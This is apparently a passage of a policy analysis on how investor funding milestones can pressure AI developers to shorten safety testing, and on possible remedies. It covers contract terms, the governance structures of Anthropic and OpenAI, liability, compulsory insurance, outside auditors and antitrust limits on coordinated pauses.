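Government influence is particularly hard to see from outside. In its April announcement, Anthropic mentions discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with US officials, but doesn't mention any request from them to limit the model. Officials might have expressed a preference privately, or Anthropic might have limited the release partly to avoid being told to.

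Leaders' beliefs can also make a developer faster or more cautious. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A manager who accepts the argument for speed might hurry a release for reasons unrelated to revenue.

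Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki also called for coordinated limits on AI development when safety work cannot keep up. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing development. People who want a coordinated slowdown are probably worried about losing ground to competitors, and removing funding milestones from one developer's contracts would not solve that problem.

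### Records that could identify the effect

The most direct evidence would be the dates and sizes of the milestones and each developer's internal records of planned releases. Researchers could then check whether executives were more likely to refuse testers' requests for more time when the company was close to a target. Under the threshold model, such refusals would be rare when the target is far away and after the investor has paid. General competition would not produce that pattern unless competitors happened to launch at the same times.

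Release dates alone provide too little data to show whether a milestone shortens testing. Suppose testing time varies between releases with a standard deviation of 15 days, and a milestone shortens it by 10 days. Researchers would need about 35 releases with a milestone and 35 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Robinson oversaw reports for 12 launches in three and a half years. At that rate, a single developer would take about 20 years to reach 70 launches. Requests for more time, repairs or restrictions are probably much more common than launches, so records of those requests would be useful sooner.

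The milestone condition on Amazon's investment in OpenAI lasted only from February to July 2026, so researchers could test its effect by comparing OpenAI's decisions in those months with the ones just before and after. However, the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month as the last payment. If OpenAI tested its models for longer from August, either the attack or the end of the condition could explain the change.

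A comparison with another developer would remove some of these problems. Suppose one developer accepts a revenue target with a deadline and cuts its average testing time from 60 days to 30, while a developer of similar models with no such target cuts its own from 60 days to 40 over the same period. If competition affected both equally, it accounts for 20 days of the first developer's cut, and the target for the other 10.

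The two developers would also have to be alike in other ways. A company that accepts a strict revenue target may have done so because it was short of money or expected to grow very fast, and either could shorten its testing even without a target. The comparison would be more convincing if the terms differed for a reason unrelated to the developers' prospects, for example because one investor writes the same milestones into all its contracts.

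## Funding terms and governance rules that could protect safety work

Investors and AI developers could reduce the pressure on safety by writing contracts that pay a developer for passing a safety test or give it more time when testing delays a release, but no published AI funding contract does either. Anthropic and OpenAI rely more on governance. Each has a body that is meant to protect its public mission and that chooses most or all of its directors. Anthropic's body has not yet faced a serious dispute, and OpenAI's earlier arrangement failed when the board tried to remove Sam Altman. So even at companies with unusual safeguards, it remains plausible that reputation, liability and governance do not offset the pressure (premise 5).

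### Funding terms that would reduce the pressure

| Term | Premise it weakens | Known use in an AI deal |
|---|---|---|
| Longer commitment, paid on fixed dates | 1 and 2: weak sales no longer hold back money | SoftBank and Nvidia to OpenAI, 2026, as reported |
| Payment for passing safety tests | 3: the measure registers safety work | None published |
| Milestone without a deadline | 4: a delay postpones the payment but does not forfeit it | Unclear, because Google's terms are secret |
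| Extension for a safety delay | 4: the same, for approved delays | None published |
| Termination payment | 2: the developer loses less if funding stops | None published |

Companies redact much of these contracts, so some of the terms may exist without outsiders knowing.

An investor that makes a longer commitment gives up part of the option to abandon. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion a quarter and the project proves hopeless just after a payment. If the investor can stop at any time, it owes nothing more, but if it has committed to a full year, it may still owe three payments, or $3 billion. It will probably want a larger share of the company in return for that commitment. The developer could also use the guaranteed money to continue a project it ought to stop, as cash-rich drug companies did in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. The investor can weaken the commitment by adding exit conditions.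 Amazon's obligation to OpenAI, for example, would have lapsed if a separate product agreement had ended.

If a milestone has no deadline, the investor has to keep the money available. Holding $10 billion in safe assets that earn 4 percent, when it could earn 10 percent elsewhere, costs the investor $600 million a year in lost returns. If the developer's value falls, the developer can exploit the arrangement by reaching the milestone later and selling shares at the old, higher price. Amazon set a final date in both of its 2026 agreements: the end of 2028 for OpenAI and 30 months after a listing for Anthropic. Near such a date, the milestone works like one with a deadline.

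An extension clause would move the deadline back by the length of any safety delay. In the earlier example of a $10 billion payment, a month of testing was worth $0.1 billion to the developer but cost $0.15 billion, mostly because the delay might make the developer miss the target. With a month's extension, the only cost would be $0.05 billion in lost sales, so the developer would test the model. The clause would have to cover planned testing as well as repairs, because otherwise the developer could still have a financial reason not to look for flaws.

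Extensions are easy to abuse. If usage is growing by 5 percent a month and the developer is 4 percent short of its target at the deadline, a one-month extension would get it the whole $10 billion. That gives it a strong reason to describe an ordinary delay as a safety delay. The contract could limit the total length of extensions and require an independent tester to confirm that safety work caused the delay.

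Laux's termination payment gives a founder less reason to disguise a failing project. A similar payment could compensate a developer for withdrawing a dangerous model. If the withdrawal costs $2 billion and the investor pays $1.5 billion, the developer loses only $0.5 billion. But the developer could also collect the $1.5 billion by declaring an unpopular model dangerous, and developers short of capital would struggle to persuade investors to accept this term.

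### Payments that depend on safety tests

Funders could make a safety milestone an extra condition for releasing a revenue tranche, or they could release a separate tranche when the developer meets the milestone. The extra condition would stop the developer from collecting the revenue tranche by selling an untested model. A separate tranche would give the developer a direct financial reason to do safety work but leave the reward for sales unchanged.

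Either form gives developers a reason to make their models look safer than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe, and all of these pass a test, along with 2 of the 20 unsafe ones. About 2 percent of the models that pass are then unsafe. If developers train their models on similar questions until 12 of the unsafe ones pass, the figure rises to 13 percent. Keeping the questions secret would make this harder, as would requiring the tester to examine the exact version the developer releases.

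A developer can also pass tests for dangerous abilities by not looking very hard. If a payment had depended on finding no advanced hacking ability in Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had a reason to test the model less thoroughly. An investor could instead pay the developer for completing and publishing the tests, whatever they find, but the developer might then run many easy ones.

Investors have little reason to ask for these terms when most of the harm would fall on third parties. Founders might have more reason to, and the sought-after founders in Goodwin's article could use their bargaining power to ask for longer deadlines or safety extensions. A developer with only one willing investor probably has too little bargaining power to do the same.

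### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety while letting investors profit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It first became a public benefit corporation, but shareholders normally elect the directors of such a company and can replace those who put safety first. Anthropic therefore gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, a special share that lets it elect and remove most of the board.

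The trust cannot itself stop a release. Anthropic says in its S-1 that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust can choose different directors, but executives can launch a model faster than a new board can form.

Even the trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on its seats being filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October 2026, before the listing. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats was empty. The trust had therefore chosen three of the sitting directors and shareholders had chosen the other three, with the chief executive breaking ties.

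Outsiders have disagreed for years about who can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders apparently could, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

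The listing gave insiders more of this power. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees vote on certain protections through a special class of shares, and the founders control the general vote. This makes it harder for an outside investor to force a faster release. But founders and employees also own ordinary shares, so they too gain when growth raises the share price.

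The founders' control depends partly on whether they agree with each other. If most of those still at Anthropic cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI. Public investors could therefore gain influence if a costly safety decision divided the founders.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, says the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms once most founders have left and their special share is gone. Someone trying to take over would then have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic by then, but thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

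### Do independent guardians make better decisions?

Weiss's objection about competence applies even when nobody overrules the trustees. Weiss distinguishes a director who neglects safety because of a conflict of interest from one who fails to recognise a danger. Removing financial interests helps with the first problem but can make the second worse, because outsiders know less about the technology than the founders do.

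Anthropic's trustees mainly choose directors, which arguably takes less technical knowledge than judging a model. Anthropic says the trust is meant to include people with expertise in AI safety and national security. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with drug trials is relevant to deciding when a product is ready, but both men would need specialists to tell them what an AI model can do.

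Weiss also doubts that public benefit status changes much. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. The status should matter more when directors can't make that argument, for example if a precaution would protect strangers from a harm that nobody could trace to the company.

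The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argue that independent guardians of a company's mission can defeat their own purpose. Their main example, as Gioino describes it, is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, although other events may have contributed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and most of the directors who had tried to remove him lost their seats.

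Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have tried this arrangement, so there is little evidence. OpenAI's directors might also have failed because they had little staff support, which would be a reason to involve employees, as Anthropic now does.

Before the listing, Fried considered Anthropic's structure the best of the three because investors could end the trust. He expected trustees who knew this to push for moderate changes and back down if investors strongly objected. That would avoid a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's, but it would also make the trust weakest when safety costs investors most. For example, the trustees might get an extra month of testing but not a year's pause.

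### OpenAI's foundation and its former profit cap

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be overruling themselves. Fried told Gioino that the current directors are hardly more constrained than the directors were in 2023.

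State attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety under an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to change the agreement because its structure was hurting the price of a stock-market listing. Changing it for that reason would mean that funding pressure had weakened a safeguard against such pressure.

Until the 2025 restructuring, OpenAI also limited how much investors and employees could earn from their stakes, to reduce their incentive to put profit before the public. Weiss objects that a cap on shares does not limit what a cloud provider gains from early access to technology or from selling more computing power. Weiss also argues that a cap can make investors less willing to take financial risks, including the risk of spending more on safety now for a larger reward later.

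Suppose releasing a model now would make an investor's stake worth 100 for certain, while developing it more carefully has an even chance of making the stake worth 300 or 20, an average of 160. The investor prefers the careful approach. But if the stake can pay no more than 100, the careful approach pays either 100 or 20, an average of 60, so the investor prefers to release now.

The result reverses if releasing early is the riskier choice. If releasing now had an even chance of returning 300 or 20, and the careful approach returned 100 for certain, the cap would make the investor favour the careful approach. Weiss's objection is therefore strongest for research that might pay off years later, and weakest for precautions against an accident that could ruin the company.

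### Warning investors before they buy

A company can protect later safety decisions by telling investors about the possibility before they invest. Suppose its shares will be worth $100, or $80 if it restricts its best model. Investors who have heard nothing about a restriction might pay $100. If the company then restricts the model, they lose 20 percent and may sue the company for misleading them. Investors who know that a restriction has a 25 percent chance would pay $95. If it happens, they would lose about 16 percent and have a much weaker complaint.

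The company pays for this protection by selling its shares for less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors may also discount the shares of any public benefit corporation. Anthropic still sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each in its November listing. A price 5 percent lower would have raised about $4 billion less.

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of the S-1 that it has to balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the risk warnings that follow, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But length does not ensure that investors notice the important parts. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, investors may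 not have allowed for the cost of a long pause.

Rijo reports a more specific warning in the amended filing: Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, concerning AI dramatically speeding up progress, that would bring extra safety rules into force. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails. The same progress could therefore trigger the rules and give the company more to lose by slowing down. Having warned investors, Anthropic's managers could defend a delay more easily, but the warning would not require one.

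A warning can also protect a careless company. If an AI model caused a disaster, the developer could tell shareholders that they knew the risk when they bought their shares. It could not make that argument to members of the public who had never agreed to the risk.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which directly weakens premise 5. In the earlier example, the developer would have borne only $2 billion of the $10 billion of harm. If it had to pay the full $10 billion, a month of testing would be worth $0.5 billion to it instead of $0.1 billion, and that increase would be enough to justify waiting despite the funding deadline.

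Liability encourages safety work only if the developer can pay and victims can prove who harmed them. A company with $1 billion of assets cannot lose more than that, so a 5 percent chance of catching the flaw is worth at most $50 million to it. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes *judgment-proof*. Liability is thus likely to influence Anthropic, with its large cash reserves, more than a small developer of an equally dangerous model.

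Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. The insurer would have to pay for an accident, so it would have a reason to prevent one. It could inspect the developer, charge more for risky conduct, refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take certain precautions, and pay for safety research that helps all its customers.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. An insurer would charge at least $100 million a year to cover it. If better testing halved the risk, the premium could fall by $50 million a year, so the developer would gain from testing that cost less than that. Without insurance, a developer with $1 billion of assets could lose only those assets, so the same improvement would be worth only $5 million a year to it. A premium also turns the risk of a rare disaster into a regular bill that managers and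 investors can see before anything goes wrong. However, a premium adds to costs without reducing revenue, so it would not affect whether a developer meets a target based only on revenue.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces total harm only if the insurer's checks and pricing prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that mainly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers, since customers already push companies to prevent faults that affect them.

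Trout thinks a suitable insurance market is unlikely to form without government action and recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer. Each would then help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to insist on good precautions. The rules would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, because such an insurer would provide no independent check.

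Insurers would have very little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. In other industries, insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or accepted paperwork as proof of safety. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

The same premium would also take a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would spend about 0.15 percent of annual revenue on a $100 million premium, while a developer with $500 million of annual revenue would spend 20 percent. Equal premiums are reasonable if the two companies' models are equally dangerous, but the smaller company would need more outside money to pay them and so would depend more on its investors.

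### Outside assessors and auditors

Independent testers could make safety work visible to investors and confirm whether a delay justified an extension. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what its own staff have. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

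Even a short delay in disclosing a fault could matter if a developer were about to sell shares, because investors might provide money before learning of the fault. This would resemble the behavior of carmakers in Xie's research, which postponed recalls until they had refinanced their debts. A funding contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to give investors its latest assessment before each payment. Informed investors might still pay, however, if the fault threatened only other people.

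Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline comes from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

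### When caution helps less careful competitors

Weiss thinks an unusual ownership structure would be impractical for most AI startups because it might put off investors and skilled staff. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither adopted such a structure, according to Gioino. If a careful developer loses enough business to careless competitors, the total harm can rise.

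Suppose two developers have 50 customers each. One causes 8 units of harm per customer and the other causes 10, for a total of 900. The first then adopts stricter rules that reduce its harm to 6 units per customer. The total falls to 800 if it keeps all its customers, but rises to 920 if 30 of them switch to its competitor. The stricter rules reduce total harm as long as fewer than 25 customers switch.

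Developers could avoid losing customers to each other by delaying together. In the earlier example, a competitor's coming launch raised the cost of a month's delay from $50 million to $120 million, more than the $100 million that testing was worth. If both developers waited, the cost might fall back to $50 million, and both would test. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow its development only as part of such an industry-wide arrangement.

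An agreement between competitors to hold back products may break American antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that jointly restrict supply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of an investigation can deter developers from cooperating even when the law would allow it. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

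Felstead suggests new guidance or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Developers could then test each other's models, report accidents to one another, or agree to pause if a model crossed a set danger threshold. An agreement to pause raises the hardest legal question because it directly limits what companies sell. A broad exemption could let them delay cheaper or better products for their own profit and claim safety as the reason, so an outside body would need to confirm the danger.

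An agreed pause would also leave customers free to switch to any developer that had not joined. A government could avoid this by requiring every developer that sells in its country to complete the same tests before release. Developers would not need an agreement with each other, but small ones would find the tests hardest to afford unless the government paid part of the cost.
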